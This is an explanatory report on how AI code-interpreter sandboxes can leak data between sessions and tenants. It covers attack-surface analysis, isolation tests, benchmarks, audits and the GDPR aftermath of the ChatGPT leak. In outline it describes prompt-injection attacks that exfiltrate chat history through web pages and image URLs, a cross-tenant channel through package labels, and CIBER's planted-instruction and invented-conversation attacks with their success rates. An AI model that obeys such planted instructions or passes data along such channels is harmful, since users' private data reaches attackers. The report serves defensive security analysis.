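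For each action or interaction, the researchers worked out which constraint should exist, checked whether it did, and then attacked it. The attack was necessary because many of ChatGPT's constraints were instructions to the model or behaviors it had learned in training. Unlike a firewall rule, which works the same way every time, such a constraint may fail when the request changes.

The team found a missing constraint between the model and the sandbox. If a user uploaded a file, deleted the conversation and opened a new one on another device, the file would still be in the sandbox. A user who then asked ChatGPT to merge all the files in the folder and shared the result could have published a document they thought they had deleted. The flaw exposed files across one user's sessions, but not across accounts. It had the same cause as the leak between custom GPTs that Embrace the Red reported.

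When using its web tools, ChatGPT required the user's confirmation before following an instruction from a web page, but it did not verify that the confirmation came from the user, so the page could supply it. ChatGPT's web front end loads images from addresses that the model writes, and an address can carry private data to the server's owner. OpenAI checked each address before loading it, but the researchers found a way to bypass the check.

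Wu and colleagues combined weaknesses in ChatGPT into one attack. If a user asked ChatGPT to open a website the attacker had prepared, the user's chat history was sent to the attacker's server. The attacker had no access to ChatGPT's internal systems and only needed to publish the site. The data came from the user's own session, and no other account was involved. The researchers reported the weaknesses to OpenAI.

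The method can reveal a missing rule as well as a broken one, which a list of flaws rarely does. But it excludes transfers between components that don't pass through the model, such as those between a sandbox and an internal server, on the view that problems there are ordinary software flaws.

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) uses the same idea for defence rather than analysis. Its system labels data by how secret or trustworthy it is and enforces rules based on those labels, with little loss of speed in tests. For example, an email from a stranger could carry a low-trust label that stops anything in it from triggering a tool. But a useful assistant sometimes has to act on outside text or send private data out, as when a user asks it to answer the email. A practical system therefore permits exceptions, each of which needs its own justification.

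### The lethal trifecta

Most users can't draw a diagram of an assistant's components. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a rule they can apply from the settings page. An attacker may be able to steal data when an assistant has all of the following:

- access to private data;
- exposure to text or images that an attacker can control;
- a way to communicate with the outside.

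To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs a way to get hostile text to the model, data worth stealing, and a way to receive that data. ShadowLeak depended on all three. Removing any one of them stops the theft, even if the model obeys every instruction it reads.

The rule is too simple to rank assistants by risk. It classes any assistant with all three properties as dangerous, whether the assistant can read one folder or a whole company's files, and many of the most useful assistants have all three. The rule also covers only data theft, and an attacker who just wants to delete files doesn't need a way to get data out. Even so, it remains in use. By the second half of 2026, Willison had filed 30 posts under the term on his blog, including one about ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in July.

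OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a checklist called the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It includes dangers that the trifecta leaves out, such as poisoned memory, misuse of tools and identities, insecure messages between agents, and failures that spread from one agent to others. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues methods for attacking AI systems by the attacker's goal at each stage, with case studies. It helps a team trace an attack from the first planted instruction to the theft. Neither provides measurements, so a team can tick every item without learning how many customers a particular weakness connects.

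### Which accounts can pass data to which

To calculate a reachability count, the analyst checks every ordered pair of accounts and counts those in which data could travel from the first to the second. Order matters because A may be able to send data to B even if B can't send data to A.

If N accounts can all write to and read from one shared store, each can send data to N − 1 others, which makes N × (N − 1) sender-receiver pairs. For 1,000 accounts, that is 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 pairs. The table compares other arrangements for the same accounts.

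| Who can write and read | Calculation | Pairs that can pass data |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes to and reads from one shared store | 1,000 × 999 | 999,000 |
| 100 organisations of 10 accounts each have separate records | 100 × 10 × 9 | 9,000 |
| One account writes and everyone reads | 1 × 999 | 999 |
| Each account sees only its own records | 1,000 × 0 | 0 |

A vulnerability list would show at most one flaw for the first row. It might also show one for the second, even though separating organisations removes 99% of the pairs, including all those between unrelated customers. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of accounts. With 2,000 accounts sharing one store, almost four million ordered pairs could exchange data, and the list would still show one flaw.

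The analyst has to include indirect paths. Suppose the provider splits the store in two, with 500 accounts on each half. That leaves 2 × 500 × 499 = 499,000 pairs of accounts that can exchange data. If a maintenance program then copies every record between the halves, all 999,000 pairs can exchange data again, even though no account's permissions have changed.

The figure is an upper limit on who could exchange data, not an estimate of how many attacks will occur. In the ChatGPT case, the attacker still had to get an instruction into the victim's session. The count also weights a slow timing channel and a label that can hold a paragraph equally. To set priorities, a provider therefore needs to know how much data each path can carry and what the sessions at either end can access.

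### The methods applied to ChatGPT's package repository

Any container could read labels that another container had written, so the repository matches the first row of the table. The next table lists what each method would probably have shown if a reviewer had used it before Check Point's researchers found the channel.

| Method | What it would have shown | Would it have flagged the problem? |
|---|---|---|
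| CVE numbers and severity scores | No entry, because writing and reading labels were normal functions | No |
| Manadhata and Wing's measure | Two exposed functions and an untrusted data item | Partly: it would have counted them, but not shown that they connected tenants |
| PEACH | A shared service in which one tenant could write what another could read | Yes, if the review included internal services |
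| Wu and colleagues' method | Nothing within its stated scope, because data passed between the sandbox and the repository | No, unless the reviewer extended it to those transfers |
| Lethal trifecta | Private data and hostile text, plus an exit if the reviewer counted the repository as one | It would have flagged the session, but probably not the repository |
| OWASP's list and ATLAS | General warnings about excessive privileges and misused tools | Only if a reviewer thought to apply them to the repository |
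| Reachability count | A path between every pair of accounts that could use the repository | Yes, if the reviewer knew the real permissions |

An analyst using Manadhata and Wing's measure should treat the containers as outside OpenAI's system, because they run customers' code. If the analyst counted them as inside because OpenAI runs them, the repository would be an internal component with no entry points of its own. Even with the containers outside, writing a label and downloading a package would get the same damage score if the server performed both with the same privileges, although only writing a label lets one customer leave a message for another.

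PEACH and the reachability count work best because both require the reviewer to ask about pairs of tenants, but that judgment relies on hindsight. A reviewer who trusted the username "reader" would have recorded the containers' account as read-only. PEACH would then have shown a harmless download service, and the reachability count for labels would have been zero. To avoid this mistake, the reviewer had to check the account's permissions on the server or try to write something with it.

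JFrog drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents used a leftover upload credential as shared memory. It now advises companies to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can access. A review based on this advice would begin with what the container can do and ignore what its designers intended.

### The missing map

All of these methods except the vulnerability list and the trifecta need a fairly complete map of the system, which customers and outside researchers don't have. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that a secure design requires identifying the complete flow of information within the model and to everything that interacts with it. A measure based on an incomplete map could be worse than none, because a low score may only mean that the analyst missed something.

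ChatGPT's history supports the objection. Outsiders found the custom GPTs' shared container and the path through DNS only by experiment, and a map drawn from public documents would have included neither. The provider has better information, but its own records can also mislead, as with the username "reader".

A map of the attack surface can be useful even if it is incomplete. OWASP's *Attack Surface Analysis Cheat Sheet* advises reviewers to group the points where data enters or leaves by type and count each type. They can draft the map in a few hours from design documents and source code, then update it as the system changes. When OpenAI let containers install packages, for example, reviewers with such a map would have had to add a new type of connection, and that alone would have been a reason to look more closely. But grouping can hide a problem if reviewers file the package repository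 under "software downloads" and never ask who can write to it.

An attack surface count can also omit some paths and still be useful for comparing versions of a system. Howard and colleagues designed their count to compare versions along a fixed set of dimensions, and a path that an analyst overlooks in both versions doesn't affect the difference between them. But if the overlooked path exists only in the newer version, the difference will be wrong.

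A provider can also err on the side of caution by assuming that a sandbox can exchange data with every other sandbox that contacts the same service, and removing a pair from the count only when someone has shown that the service keeps the two apart. Gaps in knowledge then make the score too high instead of too low. This method produces a long list of suspected paths, many of them harmless, and still can't count a service that nobody knows the sandbox can contact.

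Customers can do less, because they see only the provider's published description and what they can observe in their own sessions. They can still ask a provider which internal services a sandbox can contact, what data it can write there, and who else can read that data, all of which would have mattered in the ChatGPT case.

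## Testing isolation and dividing responsibility

Customers can test some of a provider's isolation themselves instead of relying entirely on its assurances. They can check what one session can do from inside a sandbox, and they can use a second account to check whether anything passes between the two accounts. Other tests require access to the provider's machines and logs.

### What each tester can see

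Anyone who can run code in a sandbox can list its files, read its settings, try to contact outside servers and find out what its credentials allow. Gebala, for example, tested AWS's network modes with short Python scripts and real DNS lookups.

What a customer sees inside a sandbox can be misleading about the host. Willison noted that in 2024, OpenAI told researchers in its bug bounty rules that a kernel version dated 2016 meant they were still inside the sandbox. The date probably came from a layer such as gVisor, which reports its own version number. A customer who saw it could not tell whether the host's real kernel had the latest security fixes.

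Testing with two accounts can reveal paths that look harmless from either account alone, such as the package labels that could carry data between ChatGPT accounts.

Only the provider can deliberately put two test tenants on the same host, or cancel requests at the moment most likely to cause an error and check whether replies get mixed up, as happened in March 2023. An outsider usually doesn't know whether two sessions share a machine, so if they can't reach another tenant's container, it may only be because there was none on that machine. The researcher behind ChatMate, for example, found no other tenant on his host.

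### A two-account test

A sound test places a marked record in one account and looks for it from the other:

1. The tester opens accounts A and B in separate organisations. Both belong to the tester, so the test puts no real customer's data at risk.
2. The tester generates a random marker, such as a string of 32 characters, and confirms that B can't already find it.
3. The tester puts the marker in one place in A, such as an uploaded file, and confirms that the search method finds it there.
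4. The tester searches from B, in every place B can read.
5. The tester checks whether B can change or delete A's record, then swaps the accounts and starts again.
6. The tester repeats all this with a new marker for each kind of store, including files, saved memory, conversation history, internal services and caches.

Without the check in step 3, a broken search would look like good isolation. The tester should also search with a program rather than ask the model, which could invent an answer or repeat the marker from the question. The program can compare fingerprints of the text it finds, so the marker itself never has to enter B's account.

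Caches need a different method because B can't read their contents. The tester times B's replies to a long marked text, as Gu and colleagues did in their audit of 17 companies, and uses a new text for each measurement.

The same procedure works for two users in one organisation or two sessions of one user, but passing at one of these boundaries doesn't mean the system will pass at another.

Some leaks happen only occasionally. If a fault exposes the marker with probability p in each trial, the chance that n independent trials all miss it is (1 − p)^n. A fault that leaks in 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of going undetected in 300 trials, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. A fault that leaks in one of every 10,000 trials has a 97% chance of going undetected in 300, and the tester would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of detecting it.

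Repeated trials find a fault only if they reproduce the conditions that trigger it. The March 2023 fault occurred only when a request was cancelled, so a tester who never cancelled one could have run the test indefinitely without finding it. A path that is always open, such as the package labels, would show up on the first attempt if the tester looked there.

### Ready-made test suites

Published test suites for code interpreters measure different things. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler et al., 2025) uses 51 Python tests to check whether an environment can safely run untrusted code. Nineteen look for information about the system and its files, 17 check whether code can change files or permissions, eight try to contact the outside world, and seven cover dangerous operations such as filling the disk or gaining root access.

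The researchers ran the suite on one installation of Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff ran untrusted code in gVisor and blocked almost all network traffic. The sandbox blocked every kind of outside contact, including name lookups, and every dangerous operation. However, the code could read environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts), and some of them contained keys. The finding prompted a review of whether the container needed those variables.

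To avoid damage, Rabin and colleagues inferred some results from file permissions instead of carrying out every attack, and they used harmless substitutes for the riskiest operations. All the attempts at outside contact succeeded on an ordinary research laptop, which is good evidence that those tests can detect an open path.

A name-lookup test like the one in the suite could have exposed the DNS leaks in ChatGPT's and AWS's sandboxes. The suite would not have found the channel through ChatGPT's package repository, because it never checks what a second account can read from an internal service.

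SandboxEval tests the sandbox without a model, whereas *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) tests attacks on complete agents, in which a model writes code and an interpreter runs it. Its 57,000 cases cover 25 risky tasks, such as listing sensitive files, and four kinds of attack. The attacker types the instruction directly, plants it in a tool's output, invents a conversation in which the assistant has already obeyed similar requests, or hides a trigger in the system prompt (the assistant's standing instructions). The researchers tested six models on two open-source interpreters, OpenInterpreter and OpenCodeInterpreter, which they ran in their own Docker containers.

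After each attack, CIBER's software read the model's reply and checked the container for changed files and new processes, because a model can refuse in words and still run the code. When the attackers used ordinary language, 56.3% of attacks succeeded and the agents refused only 11.3%. Invented conversations worked best, at 73.3%, and hidden triggers worst, at 20.3%. GPT-5-mini had the lowest overall rate, but 48.0% of attacks still succeeded against it.

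The interpreter's design also affected the results. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on both, attacks using invented conversations succeeded 87.1% of the time on OpenInterpreter and 66.9% on OpenCodeInterpreter, which scans code before running it. Attacks through tool output succeeded slightly more often on OpenCodeInterpreter (72.4%) than on OpenInterpreter (69.6%). On OpenCodeInterpreter, the researchers carried out these attacks by replacing the model's code with their own, so the model had no chance to refuse.

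CIBER counts an attack as successful if the attacker's code has its intended effect inside a container. That effect can be harmless, such as listing the files in an empty, disposable container, so the success rates are weak evidence of the danger to other tenants.

*Running in CIRCLE* (Chua, 2025) tested code interpreters that OpenAI and Google run on their own servers. The benchmark's 1,260 prompts request code that uses a lot of processor time, memory or disk space. Sixty make the request directly, and the other 1,200 pair each of 60 tasks with each of 20 innocent-sounding explanations, such as needing to calibrate a system that adds servers automatically. A separate model, GPT-4.1, classified the outcomes.

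The seven models refused between 0.5% and 7.1% of the requests. OpenAI's o4-mini refused the most requests but also completed the most, 70.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview timed out on 65.1% of requests, probably in part because Google stopped code after 30 seconds. Chua treats timeouts as a possible sign of resource exhaustion, but they can also mean that the provider's limit worked. The timeouts are harder to interpret because the paper gives the benchmark's own time limit as five minutes in one place and three in another.

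Chua concludes that an innocent-sounding explanation makes a request more dangerous. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29.3% of the disguised requests timed out, compared with 6.7% of the direct ones. But the two groups contained different tasks, so the disguised tasks may have taken longer to run regardless of their wording.

| Test suite | Does it count the model's refusals? | Does it check the environment? | Does it look for leaks between tenants? |
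|---|---|---|---|
| SandboxEval | No | Yes | No |
| CIRCLE | Yes | Only whether the code finished or timed out | No |
| CIBER | Yes | Yes, it looks for changed files and processes | No |

A provider could therefore do well on all three while its customers' containers exchanged data through a shared service.

### When one tenant uses up a shared machine

A tenant can harm others without reading any of their data. If one session's code takes most of a host's processor time, the other sessions slow down. If it fills the memory, the kernel has to stop a program, which may belong to another tenant. If it fills a shared disk, other sessions can't save their files. The cause can be an attack or a badly written calculation.

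Providers normally limit the resources each session can use. OpenAI lets developers choose 1, 4, 16 or 64 GB of memory for a code interpreter container, and the choice is fixed for the container's life. Such limits fully protect other sessions on the same host only if the host has enough for every session to reach its limit at once. A provider may allocate more than the host has because most sessions use little.

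A host can run out of memory even when every session stays within its limit. Suppose a host has 64 GB and runs 100 sessions, each limited to 1 GB. The sessions fit if each uses half a gigabyte, for a total of 50 GB, but if 70 of them use their full allowance at the same time, they need 70 GB and some will fail. An attacker with enough accounts could cause this on purpose, so a provider also needs limits for each customer and some control over how many accounts one person can open. OpenAI's code interpreter limits each organisation to 100 requests a minute.

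A memory limit on a container doesn't protect the package repository, the conversation database or the model server. One tenant can overload these services with requests from a very small container, so each service needs its own limits.

CIRCLE doesn't measure this harm. Chua kept the prompts within the usual limits, such as 1 to 2 GB of memory, to avoid damage, and did not observe other customers' sessions. A provider could measure the effect by running a heavy program in one test session and timing a fixed task in another on the same host. A customer should not try this on a live service, because a successful test would slow down or crash other customers' sessions.

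### What providers and customers control

Only the provider can maintain the isolation boundaries between tenants. Business customers decide how much they stand to lose if a boundary fails, and they have to build any boundaries between their own users.

| Matter | What the provider controls | What the business customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Containers or microVMs, placement on hosts, security updates | Which users share an organisation, and which requests reuse a container |
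| Network access | Whether the chosen setting works, including for name lookups and internal services | The setting and the list of permitted destinations |
| Credentials | Storage outside the sandbox, if the product offers it | The permissions of roles and connectors |
| Retention | Deletion when a session or container expires | What to upload, and when to delete a session or stored file |
| Shared resources | Limits for each tenant and spare capacity | The size of its containers and limits for its own users |

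Default settings can differ even within one company. The sandboxes that OpenAI hosts for developers' agents can contact the internet unless the developer turns access off or restricts it to a list of up to 100 hosts. The network policy in OpenAI's *Containers* allows either no access or access only to listed domains. A developer who moves an application from one product to the other could accidentally open its network access.

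OpenAI gives each agent session a separate workspace and may delete it after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals. Copies of finished output files can still be downloaded afterwards, so deleting the workspace doesn't remove every copy of the data. OpenAI also warns that code written by the agent can read environment variables, and tells developers to keep secrets in a separate vault. Doing so would have prevented the key exposure that SandboxEval found in Dyff.

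Some companies have zero data retention agreements with Anthropic, under which it doesn't store their prompts and answers after responding. These agreements exclude Anthropic's code execution tool, so the usual 30-day retention limit still applies to uploaded files and program output. Anthropic also says that in recent versions of the tool, values a Python program held in memory can survive into later requests that reuse the container. A developer who deletes one client's files and then reuses the container for another client could therefore expose the first client's data.

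AWS's *Session management*, written during the 2025 preview of its code interpreter, says that AWS wipes the memory of a session's microVM when the session ends. AWS claims that this eliminates "any risk of cross-session data leakage." The page mentions both a clean-up at the end of the session and a 30-day retention period for session data, but it doesn't explain which data remain, so a customer with strict deletion duties would need to ask AWS.

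According to *Azure OpenAI Code Interpreter*, an answer on the Microsoft Learn support forum, a container on Azure lasts about an hour, with a 20-minute limit on idle time. A forum answer is not a contractual promise, so a company that depends on those limits should get them in writing.

Customers can choose a secure setting and still lose data if the provider doesn't enforce it, as with the DNS lookups left open in AWS's Sandbox mode. They can also lose data when the provider's isolation holds, if they give a public chatbot a role with too many permissions.

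### Audit reports and bug bounties

Because customers can't inspect the provider's side, many ask for an audit report. A common one is SOC 2, in which an independent accountant assesses a provider's controls over security and sometimes other matters, such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six to 12 months.

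Such a report can show that staff installed security updates on time or promptly removed former employees' access. Auditors mostly examine records and samples and don't normally try to break out of a sandbox. The username "reader" in ChatGPT's containers could easily have misled them. A penetration test, in which hired specialists attack the system, would have been more likely to find the channel through the package repository, but only if its scope included internal services and two test accounts.

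A customer reading a SOC 2 report should check whether it covers the code interpreter, because a report on the provider's main chat service may leave out newer tools. The customer should also check which exceptions the auditor found and which controls the auditor assumed customers would operate.

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI's 2024 rules excluded running code inside the code interpreter's sandbox, because the product is designed to do that. A researcher who claimed to have run code outside the sandbox had to include system information as evidence. The exclusion is sensible, but some serious leaks, such as the one between custom GPTs, don't require escaping the sandbox, and a researcher might wrongly assume that the rules excluded them too.

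A bug bounty rewards outside researchers for finding flaws and gives them a place to report them. It can't show a customer that the system is safe, because a short list of published flaws may mean that few exist, that few people looked, or that the company fixed others without disclosing them. Researchers also generally have to stop before they open a real customer's data, so their reports can show that a leak between tenants was possible, but usually not whether one had already happened.

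### Legal duties after a leak

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes accidental disclosure, so leaking one customer's personal data to another can be a breach even without an attacker. The law assigns duties by role. The controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. When a business puts its clients' records into an assistant, the business is normally the controller and the assistant's provider is the processor. A provider is normally the controller for its consumer service.

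Under the rules in force at the time of the March 2023 leak, a processor had to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller then had to notify the data-protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless it was unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk was high, the controller generally had to tell the affected people as well. Both parties had to maintain security appropriate to the risk, but a breach did not by itself prove that they had failed to.

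A business customer can't report a leak it doesn't know about, so its contract should state how quickly the provider will notify it of a leak and what details the notice will include. To work out whose data the leak exposed, the customer needs its own records of who used the assistant and which files they uploaded. A researcher's demonstration between two test accounts would not normally trigger these reporting duties, because it exposes no real person's data.

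The ChatGPT leak led to a legal case in Italy, but the case did not permanently settle whether OpenAI had a duty to report the leak. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an investigation after press reports, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). In that decision, it fined OpenAI €15 million for several alleged violations, including failing to notify it of the leak, lacking a legal basis for training on personal data, and having no age checks. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), a law firm's summary, puts the number of affected users in Italy at 440. In the authority's view, OpenAI had to notify the regulator of every country whose residents the leak affected.

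On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Italian authority no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country normally answers to that country's authority in cross-border cases. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before the recognition. The court disagreed and ruled that Italy should have transferred the open case to Ireland.

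The court did not consider whether OpenAI should have reported the leak. In its June commentary, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to deal with the allegations. As of 21 November 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) listed no step after the annulment.
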